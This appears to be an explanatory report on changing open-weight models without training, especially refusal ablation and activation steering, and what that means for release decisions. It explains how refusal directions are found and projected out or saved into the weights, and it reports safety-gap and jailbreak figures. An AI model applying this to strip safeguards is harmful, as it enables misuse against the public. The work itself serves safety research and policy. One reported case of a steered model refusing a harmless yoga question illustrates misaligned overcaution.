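# Changing open-weight AI models without training: what non-experts can gain, and what it means for release decisions

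## Open weights, trained refusal and the three meanings of uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The term is narrower than "open source". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, points out that most developers who publish a model's weights don't publish the training data or training code. Open weights have considerable benefits, because people can run a model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect, and study its inner workings directly. But people can also alter whatever the developer built in for safety. Retraining is the best-known way to alter a model. Several other ways need no training, and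 researchers have studied them much less.

### How a model produces text

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, give the example of a model that receives "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability for each possible next word: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and so on. Software picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the next prediction puts 0.77 on "the". (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

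The model only supplies probabilities. Choosing a word is a separate step, and the same model can produce different texts depending on how that is done. A program that always takes the most likely word would continue with "all" every time, while one that draws at random according to the probabilities would do so a little less than half the time.

The probabilities come out of a very long calculation, and the weights are the fixed numbers in it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. They stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the intermediate results, which differ with every input. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, and each of its layers adds two things to that list:

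activations after this layer = activations after the previous layer + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network processes each position by itself. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by another fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Since all the layers add to one running total, anything a person inserts or removes halfway through affects the rest of the calculation. Mixture-of-experts models split the feed-forward part into many sub-networks, called "experts", and a router selects a few of them for each token. A person can also intervene in that selection.

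### How a model learns to refuse

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Facts, arithmetic and programming all help with prediction, so the model picks them up. Yet the 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin) stresses the limits of what one can expect from a model trained only on this task. Such a model may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It also has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests.

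Developers deal with both problems in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples, including polite refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use adversarial training, which *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes as inventing attacks that draw out harmful behaviour and then training the model to refuse them. The resulting weights give a high probability to the opening words of a refusal whenever a request looks harmful.

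Training a model to refuse in this way mostly leaves its knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a study by Jain and colleagues (2023), which found that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If that holds for refusal, a model that declines to answer may still have a latent capability, meaning one that would appear if the model did not refuse and the user elicited it well. The wrapper description has exceptions, but it explains why access to such capabilities depends so much on how hard the refusal is to remove.

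### Which safeguards survive a download

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds by how much control the developer needs over the environment where the model runs. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train the model to refuse, surround it with controls such as filters on inputs and outputs, or restrict who may use it. The first two are properties of the weights, so every copy of the model has them, whereas filters and access rules are properties of a service.

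Monitoring a hosted model works because every request passes through the developer's servers, and a ban works because the user needs an account there. Somebody who runs the weights on a home computer sends the developer nothing and has no account to lose. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these for a downloaded copy. A developer can publish the weights with a filter, a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model, but this does not solve the problem because users can trivially disable it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

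In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Sites that distribute models can still remove one, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

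*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is a little too strong, because the framework also recommends filtering hazardous material out of the training data, and a model cannot reveal from memory something it never learned, even if it stops refusing. But developers of leading open-weight models usually rely on refusal, so the changes that matter most here are those that weaken it.

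### A scale of changes

It helps to arrange the possible changes by how deep they go into the model.

| Change | What the person alters | Further training? | Can the result be shared as a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that goes into the model | No | No, only the text |
| Decoding change | The rule for choosing words, or the amount of output | No | No, only the settings |
| Live change to activations or routing | Intermediate results, or the choice of experts, during each run | No | Not as weights alone: software must repeat the change in every run |
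| Lasting weight edit without training | The weights, by direct calculation | No | Yes |
| Light fine-tuning | Some weights or a small add-on, by training on a modest set of examples | Yes | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights, by training | Yes | Yes |

The table's order only roughly tracks the cost of each change and does not indicate how much harm the change can do. Prompting leaves the model as its developer released it and also works on hosted models. "Tampering" covers the lower part of the table, from live changes onward. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, 2025) uses the term for modifications to activations or weights, as opposed to tests that vary only the input. Tampering mostly requires access to the weights, but some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which Tse and colleagues note can also override its safeguards.

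Refusal ablation, popularly called abliteration, removes the direction in a model's activations that researchers have linked to refusal. A person can do this without training, either live in each run or by changing the weights once and saving the result. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore mention it twice in their survey of threats, under changes to weights and under changes to internal states. It belongs on both sides of the usual distinction between quick tricks at run time and proper modification of a model. Saving the edited weights produces a modified copy that other people can download and run like any other model, so how easy a change is to make is a separate question from how easy it is to use.

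There is more evidence for the bottom of the table than for the middle. Casper and colleagues report that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, even though other interventions are known to impair safety, such as pruning (deleting parts of a network), merging two models and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory).

### Threat models

Whether any of these changes is dangerous depends on who makes it and why. A threat model explicitly describes an actor and that actor's access, resources and goal. "A person who can install software but cannot train or edit a model, with a home computer and a few free weekends, wants to do a particular thing" comes much closer to a threat model than "someone misuses the model", and it also describes the non-expert considered here.

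*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the actor in more detail, by technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. It also compiles descriptions of threat actors from the safety policies of twelve AI developers, for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberattacks. Magic, a coding company, described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled actor" or "terrorists", and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an actor. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions, though they are the ones who cannot correct a mistake after release.

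The choice of actor changes what a test can establish. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with full access to weights and activations, and searches many configurations of each attack for the most damaging one. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but a developer can learn little from it about a person who has never trained a model and would not know which configuration to try.

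### Willingness, capability and human uplift

People who write about altered models often use "uplift" to mean three different things. Suppose a hobbyist wants to repair an old door lock, but the model refuses to discuss lock mechanisms.

Suppose somebody alters the model and it now explains how the pins, springs and cylinder fit together. If it was already able to give that explanation, the alteration has only stopped it from refusing. Researchers measure this change by compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

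Now suppose the original model confused the pins with the springs when it did answer, but gets them right after further training on locksmiths' manuals. This is an increase in capability, which can be tested with questions that no model would refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measure compliance and accuracy separately, then combine them to estimate the safety gap, the difference that removing the safeguards makes to a model's effective dangerous capability.

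Neither result shows that the hobbyist repairs the lock. Human uplift is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with the other resources available, which here include a library book and any number of videos. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a ratio for it:

U = performance of the human with AI ÷ performance of the human alone

If hobbyists repair four locks in ten without the model and six in ten with it, U is 1.5. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio has two weaknesses. It depends on what "alone" includes, since any model looks impressive when compared with a hobbyist without even a book. It also does not show the starting success rate, so rises from 1% to 5% and from 20% to 100% both give a U of 5, though few people would find them equally worrying.

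The three kinds of uplift do not always occur together. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability, because without that condition their search found models that scored as harmful but may have been too damaged to give anyone practical help. Such a model is more willing but less capable. A capable and willing model may still be no help to a person who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones or who lacks the tools to act on them. A change in willingness alone can produce human uplift if the model's refusal was all that kept the person from getting useful help.

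Leading organisations also use the word "uplift" differently, according to a comparison in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research institute RAND means any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute means the help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic's usage has a similar focus on weapons but no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom uses the term, but has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. A reported "uplift" from an altered model therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these was measured. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that the concept becomes clearer with an explicit threat model that includes an actor, motivations and resources.

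### More danger, or more people who can reach it

The central question is whether changing a model without training adds danger that fine-tuning does not, or mainly lets more people reach the same danger. Fine-tuning can make a model both more willing and more capable. The no-training route would add danger of its own only if it got something out of a model that fine-tuning cannot, for instance by defeating a safeguard that withstands retraining. If it never does, a developer who has tested a model under the strongest available fine-tuning already knows how dangerous the model can be made. Tse and colleagues advise developers to assess roughly that upper limit.

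Evidence for a wider group would have to show that people who could never have fine-tuned a model now alter one themselves, or that altered copies appear sooner and in greater numbers because they have become cheaper to make. Shared copies complicate this because a person who downloads one doesn't need to know whether its maker used training. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Users who download a ready-made copy don't need the skill, but they still need a reason to want one.

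## How the effect of removing safeguards is measured

Comparing a no-training intervention with fine-tuning requires a measure that works for both and separates a model's willingness to answer from its skill. Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI multiply accuracy by compliance, because a model is of little use to a malicious user if it always answers wrongly or always refuses.

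### Accuracy times compliance

A model's effective dangerous capability is its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in reply to harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it as

E = A × C

where A is accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects and C is compliance. Both run from 0 to 1. The safety gap is then the change in E:

safety gap = (A after × C after) − (A before × C before)

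Take an invented model that gets 80% of the questions right and answers 4% of harmful requests.

| What changes | A | C | E | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.032 | – |
| Compliance rises | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy rises | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Compliance rises, accuracy falls | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.652 |

Five extra points of accuracy make almost no difference in a model that refuses 96 requests out of 100. In the last row, the alteration has damaged the model, but E is still more than twenty times its value before the alteration.

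A little arithmetic splits any safety gap into a part due to willingness and a part due to accuracy:

willingness part = change in C × average of A before and after

accuracy part = change in A × average of C before and after

The two parts always add up to the whole gap. In the last row the willingness part is 0.91 × 0.76 = 0.692 and the accuracy part is −0.08 × 0.495 = −0.040, which makes 0.652. (Using averages avoids having to decide which of the two changed first.)

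The formula also shows where fine-tuning could outperform a no-training intervention. Raising A from 0.80 to 0.85 adds only 0.002 to E when the model complies with 4% of requests, but 0.045 when it complies with 90%. New knowledge therefore matters mainly once a model has stopped refusing. Since C cannot exceed 1, E cannot exceed A, so an intervention that only removes refusal can at most expose what the model already knew. If such an intervention brings C close to 1, fine-tuning can do substantially better only by improving accuracy.

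### The Safety Gap Toolkit study

Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They compared the original models with refusal-ablated versions and with several fine-tuned versions, some trained on a few dozen harmful requests with compliant answers and others trained only on safe answers.

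The team measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The team counted whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the next token as the model's answer, without waiting for a written reply. This meant that a model that was about to refuse still got a score.

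The team measured compliance using a different set of 1,111 open-ended harmful questions written by another language model. An automatic evaluator called StrongREJECT classified each reply as compliant or not. The team also asked every version 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the replies, to check whether the alteration had damaged the model's ordinary answers.

The published figures for biology give the following gaps after refusal ablation:

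| Model | Accuracy, original → ablated | Compliance, original → ablated | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.03 → 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.41 |
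| Qwen 32B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.20 → 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.98 | 0.65 |

Ablation changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in either direction in any of the three subjects. For Llama 8B, the willingness part of the gap is 0.720 and the accuracy part is 0.005. This fits the description of refusal training as a thin wrapper around a model's knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This is broadly right, but the pattern is uneven. Among the Llama models, the gap grows up to 8B and then shrinks at 70B, because the original 70B model already answered 18% of the harmful biology questions. Among the Qwen models, much of the widening comes from differences between the original models. The original 1.5B model complied with three in four requests, so there was little refusal to remove, while the larger ones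 refused far more. E after ablation rises steadily with size in both families, from 0.38 to 0.81 in Llama and from 0.60 to 0.82 in Qwen. It is more useful than the gap for a developer who wants to know how dangerous a released model could become, because a model that never refused anything has a safety gap of zero and may be just as dangerous.

The largest model, Llama 405B, is missing from the table because the team could not produce a good refusal-ablated version of it. The method also failed on the smallest Qwen. The team did fine-tune the 405B model on harmful examples, which raised its compliance in biology from 3% to 80% while its accuracy stayed at 0.85, giving a gap of 0.65. The claim that the trend continues up to the largest model therefore depends on fine-tuning alone.

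Where the study tested both ablated and fine-tuned versions of a model, the ablated version complied with more of the biology requests than any fine-tuned version, and its answers degraded less. On the trivia questions, Llama 8B scored 0.93 originally, 0.92 after ablation and 0.70 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Fine-tuned Llama models typically lost 10 to 30 points, though larger models lost less, and the 405B model trained on harmful examples lost about five. Fine-tuning on safe answers alone also raised compliance substantially, to 86% in one version of Llama 8B, so a developer can weaken a safeguard this way unintentionally.

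This result does not show that ablation works better than fine-tuning in general. The fine-tuning runs were short, used little data, and were designed to remove refusal, whereas someone who wanted a more capable model would train it on the relevant subject. A hundred trivia questions are also a limited test of quality. The models are old, dating from 2024, and had fairly ordinary refusal training. Dombrowski and colleagues note that they tested no model with safeguards built to resist tampering.

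### What the product leaves out

The ideal test would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and note that publishing one could be a security risk. They call their product a proxy. A companion summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), says the test sets are deliberately small and may not reveal everything a model can do.

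Multiplying two averages assumes that willingness and knowledge are unrelated across questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of questions and is willing to answer half of them. The product is 0.25, but the true share of correct answers could be anywhere from zero to 0.5, depending on whether the questions it is willing to answer are the ones it knows. This matters for original models, which refuse some kinds of request more than others, but much less after ablation. With A at 0.74 and C at 0.98, the share of correct answers has to lie between 0.72 and 0.74, provided both figures apply to the same questions.

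The more serious weakness is that accuracy (A) is measured on harmless multiple-choice questions, while compliance (C) is measured on harmful open-ended ones. Picking the right option out of four is easier than writing a correct explanation. A model that guessed at random and complied with every request would have an E of 0.25 without knowing anything. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy may overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes. E also leaves out the user, so it does not measure human uplift.

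### Who decides that a model complied

A refusal is usually obvious to a human reader, but researchers have thousands of replies to sort, so they mostly use software to measure compliance, one of the two factors in the product.

The simplest method searches replies for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical version, which counts a reply as compliant if it contains none of 30 such phrases, is at least ten characters long and isn't an error message. This method can mistake a reply that apologises and then helps for a refusal, or an unusually worded refusal for compliance. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give the example of a model that is asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and replies with a warning to keep detergent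 away from children. Phrase matching counts this as a successful attack because the warning doesn't open with a familiar refusal. It also misclassified every incoherent reply in their tests, which is a concern here because altering a model's weights can make its replies incoherent.

The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority 88% of the time. A phrase-matching rule wrongly flagged 23% of harmless replies, and one small trained classifier missed 74% of harmful ones.

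Davis and colleagues found much larger disagreements among three small judge models. For one method of attack, the reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. Scoring doesn't account for all of that difference, because the judge also guided the attack while it ran. Their refusal ablation results don't have this problem, because the scoring came after the edit. The same ablated model complied with 88% of requests according to phrase matching, 40% according to the StrongREJECT rubric and 12% according to a model that answered only yes or no. With an accuracy of 0.75, these compliance rates would give values of E from 0.09 to 0.66.

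In their own remedy, a model reads only the reply, infers what request it would answer, and then compares that inferred request with the real one and some decoys. This method almost never mistakes a refusal for compliance, and it narrowed the 82-point spread to 12 points. But it also misses a good deal of real compliance. On replies that human readers had marked as fulfilling the request, its average error was above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

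Automatic judges can work well if people check their verdicts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared its main judge with human raters on 97 replies and found 94.8% agreement. In all five disagreements, the judge classified the reply as compliant and both raters classified it as safe.

How much such errors distort a safety gap depends on whether they change when the model does. Let f be the share of refusals that a judge counts as compliance, and m the share of compliant replies that it misses. Then

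measured C = f + (1 − f − m) × true C

If f and m are the same before and after the alteration, the measured rise is smaller than the true one, so removing safeguards looks less effective than it was. With f at 0.23 and m at zero, a true rise of 0.91 appears as 0.70. The effect is exaggerated only if the judge becomes more generous after the edit, for instance because the model has lost its stock phrases and now avoids the question in other words. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that phrase counts and an automatic judge differed by an average of seven percentage points per edited model, and agreed much less after editing than before. There were no human labels to show which was right.

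In the Toolkit study, StrongREJECT recorded compliance of 3% or less in the original versions of the three smallest Llama models, so it can't have been counting many ordinary refusals as compliance there. The rise to 98% in Llama 8B is too large to be mostly a scoring error, unless the edit produced many empty replies that the evaluator scored as real ones. That is unlikely, because the model's trivia score barely changed. Smaller differences, such as ten points between two methods, are less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reliable evaluation of safeguards among the field's unsolved problems.

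### Compliance without competence

Measuring refusals, even perfectly, does not show whether the answers are any good. The clearest demonstration comes from programming, where results are easier to check. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of a Qwen coding model to introduce one well-known security weakness into sound programs, so that the flawed code could be used to train flaw detectors. The 14B model refused every time, the 7B model refused often on one collection of programs and seldom on another, and the 3B model almost never refused.

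Refusal ablation cut refusals to zero or nearly zero at every model size, and more than 93% of the code the models wrote was still valid. The 14B model, which had refused every request before ablation, then succeeded in 88–97% of cases. The 7B model succeeded in 89–90%, but the 3B model managed only 25–48%. The 3B model had rarely refused even before ablation, so refusal can't explain its failures. In the terms used above, its C was already close to 1 and its low A limited its success, so ablation could add little.

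The experiment covers one weakness, one programming language and one family of models. Three analysis programs checked the output, and two of the researchers read everything that at least one program flagged. They did not read the rest, so they may have missed a few successes.

The reverse also occurs, with willingness rising while skill barely improves. *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three small models with only ten misuse requests. One form of refusal removal raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but it raised the score on legitimate security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Fine-tuning raised that score to 0.87.

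A related line of research asks how much accuracy a model loses when a user gets past its refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. A jailbreak leaves the weights and activations alone, so it isn't tampering, but the measurement problem is the same: hardly anyone is qualified to mark the answers to dangerous questions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round this. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to overcome the refusal, and marked the answers against a key. They could then calculate

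jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

where the original accuracy is that of the model before it learned to refuse, and the accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answered. In the invented example above, the fall from 0.80 to 0.72 would be a tax of 10%.

The worst jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. That loss would lower an A of 0.80 to 0.064, and E would be about 0.06 even if the model complied with 95% of requests. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy little or not at all, and how often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer was. Accuracy also fell when the refusals came from a model's own safety training. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most school mathematics problems after the team reworded them to involve things like bombs, and jailbreaks that got it to answer reduced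 its accuracy by up to 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues saw no sign that larger Llama models lost less performance. Newer evidence suggests that more capable models do lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for the weakest Claude model tested and 7.7% for the strongest, with larger losses on reasoning tasks than on recall.

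The jailbreak tax probably comes more from awkward prompts than from the loss of refusal itself. Nikolić and colleagues also fine-tuned their models to undo the refusal they had trained into them, and the models largely kept their accuracy in both subjects. This is consistent with the near-constant accuracy of the ablated Llama and Qwen models. A developer therefore has little reason to hope that removing refusal from a model's weights will make it much worse at answering.

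## Activation steering and the removal of refusal

Refusal ablation is one use of activation steering, which means adding or removing a chosen direction in a model's internal activations while it runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) mentions more ordinary uses, such as reducing invented facts, controlling a model's persona and improving its reasoning. The simple arithmetic of steering helps explain why it can undo refusal so easily but has trouble teaching a model anything.

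### Concepts as directions

The list of numbers that a model keeps for each token gives the coordinates of a point in a space with up to several thousand dimensions, one for each number. A common hypothesis is that models represent many concepts, such as humour, sentiment or the language of a text, roughly as directions in this space. If so, the further the point lies in the direction for humour, the more strongly the model represents the text as funny.

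Researchers can estimate a direction by running the model on two kinds of input and subtracting one average from the other:

v = average activation on inputs with the concept − average activation on inputs without it

Averaging cancels out most of the differences between individual inputs, but any other systematic difference between the two groups remains. If the harmful requests are also longer than the harmless ones, v will partly represent length.

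There are two basic ways to use the result. A person can add some multiple of v to an activation h:

h' = h + av

Here a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the activation the other way. Or a person can project the direction out:

h' = h − r(r·h)

In this formula, r is v rescaled to a length of one. Multiplying the matching numbers in the lists r and h and adding the results gives r·h, which measures how far h extends along r.

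As an example, an invented model has activations of only two numbers, which average (5, 5) on requests it refuses and (2, 1) on requests it answers. Then v is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). A new request produces the activation (4, 7), which extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8 units along r.

| Operation | Calculation | Result | Units along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (4, 7) | 8 |
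| Add v | (4, 7) + (3, 4) | (7, 11) | 13 |
| Subtract v | (4, 7) − (3, 4) | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Project out r | (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

Subtracting v takes 5 units from every activation, which is too little here and would be too much for an activation that had only 2. Projection removes whatever amount an activation has along r and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. But it does this to every input, so a harmless request at (2, 1) also loses its 2 units, even though they may have had nothing to do with refusal.

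### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Projecting it out made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them start refusing harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

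The edit did little damage to the models' general ability. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Dombrowski and colleagues later found the same in newer models, where accuracy stayed almost constant.

Arditi and colleagues called their finding an existence proof and cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or something with no simple name. In one small model, they found that a type of jailbreak prompt strongly suppressed the same direction, so some jailbreaks may work through the same mechanism as ablation.

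They also thought the new method made it slightly easier to remove an open-weight model's safeguards but did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. People already knew that fine-tuning could remove these safeguards, though the new method was simpler because it needed neither training nor examples of harmful answers. This judgement applied to models available in 2024, and they did not measure how many more people could now make such a change.

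### Why a saved edit has the same effect

Removing a direction from the activations while the model runs gives the same results as editing the weights once to remove it. This is because activations are running totals, and removing a direction from a total is the same as removing it from each of the amounts added together.

Suppose that two parts of the invented model contributed (1, 2) and (3, 5), which add up to (4, 7). They extend 2.2 and 5.8 units along r. Removing the part along r from each leaves (−0.32, 0.24) and (−0.48, 0.36), which add up to (−0.8, 0.6), as in the table. Each contribution comes from multiplying some input by a table of fixed weights, so someone can recalculate those weights once so that they never produce anything along r. Arditi and colleagues show that the two methods are mathematically equivalent, so their measurements of the live change also apply to the saved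 one.

Sharing a steering vector is very different from sharing an edited model. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) report that a vector for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up less than 10 kilobytes. But the vector is useless without software to apply it, whereas an edited model needs only the programs that run the original.

### One direction or several

The practical finding has largely held up in later research, but the explanation has changed. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that had the desired effects. They found cones with several dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. If b₁ and b₂ are two edges of such a cone, any mixture of them in positive amounts also controls refusal.

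Several directions could still be one mechanism seen from different angles, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that work independently. Being at right angles is not enough for this, because removing one direction early in the calculation can change how strongly another appears later. They required that interfering with one direction should leave the other undisturbed through the layers, and they still found more than one. (Strictly, this approach stretches the idea of a no-training intervention. The model's weights stay fixed, but the direction itself is the product of training.)

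Models also refuse for different reasons. A request may be dangerous, make no sense, or ask for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly different, and some pairs were nearly at right angles, yet adding any one of them had much the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it ought to refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. One produced remarks about not being human, another short expressions of confusion, and others warnings about the law.

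Removing directions had more selective effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but 30–50% of the refusals of confused or impossible requests remained. In a pooled test, removing a direction that combined all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 70–87% of refusals, depending on the model. Directions for single kinds generally did much worse, and in Gemma none reversed more than about 14%. These low figures are hard to reconcile with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who had earlier removed far more refusals from two of the same models with one direction. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in how well the two teams estimated their directions.

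Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably in two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Adding more brought little improvement, and several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions were not enough when the model refused because of an instruction to turn down every request, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing those directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent.

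Cheng and colleagues help explain why one direction can be enough without being the only one that works. They traced which of a model's internal connections carry the effect of a steering vector, and found that roughly a tenth of the connections accounted for 85% of it. In two models, they also compared three vectors obtained by different methods. The vectors were not very similar, but the sets of connections they acted through overlapped by about 90%, and the set traced for one vector worked for the others. Different directions therefore seem to act through largely the same connections, at least in those two models and when applied at the same depth.

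The mechanism behind refusal may be separate from a model's recognition of harm. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. If so, a model that has lost its refusals may still be able to tell which requests are dangerous.

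The dispute makes little difference to someone who wants to remove safety refusals from an ordinary chat model, since one well-estimated direction has usually been enough. It matters more to developers, because if many directions lead to the same result, protecting only the best-known one probably does not protect the model.

### Does steering make a model more capable?

Refusal ablation can make a model look much more capable without adding any skill, as it did with the largest coding model that Carleo and colleagues tested. To find out whether steering adds skill, researchers need tasks that the model did not refuse before steering.

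Cui and Chen ran such a test on three open-weight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method works with any set of questions with known answers. It sorts the questions by whether the model answers them correctly and builds a steering vector from the difference between the two groups. They tried several versions of the method on 18 tasks, ran each task 15 times with different random divisions of the data, and scored the steered models on questions not used to build the vector.

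Fifteen of the tasks concerned behaviour. In the bias tasks, for example, a model reads about two strangers and is asked which of them is untrustworthy. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The other three tasks tested what Cui and Chen call intelligence: school science, a science test that requires some general knowledge, and questions from the American law school admission test.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average gain with the best version |
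|---|---|---|
| Bias | 10 | 10.1 points |
| Morality | 3 | 5.2 points |
| Alignment (flattery and truthfulness) | 2 | 34.8 points |
| Intelligence | 3 | No consistent gain |

The alignment figure calls for some caution because adding the published gains on the flattery task to the published starting scores puts all three models slightly above 100%. The gains are large in any case, and the contrast with the intelligence tasks doesn't depend on them.

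The exception was a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. It gained 2.6 to 7.2 points on the three intelligence tasks, while the other two models gained at most three points and usually nothing. It also had the lowest starting scores, so steering may have helped it use knowledge it was failing to apply. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a real increase in ability.

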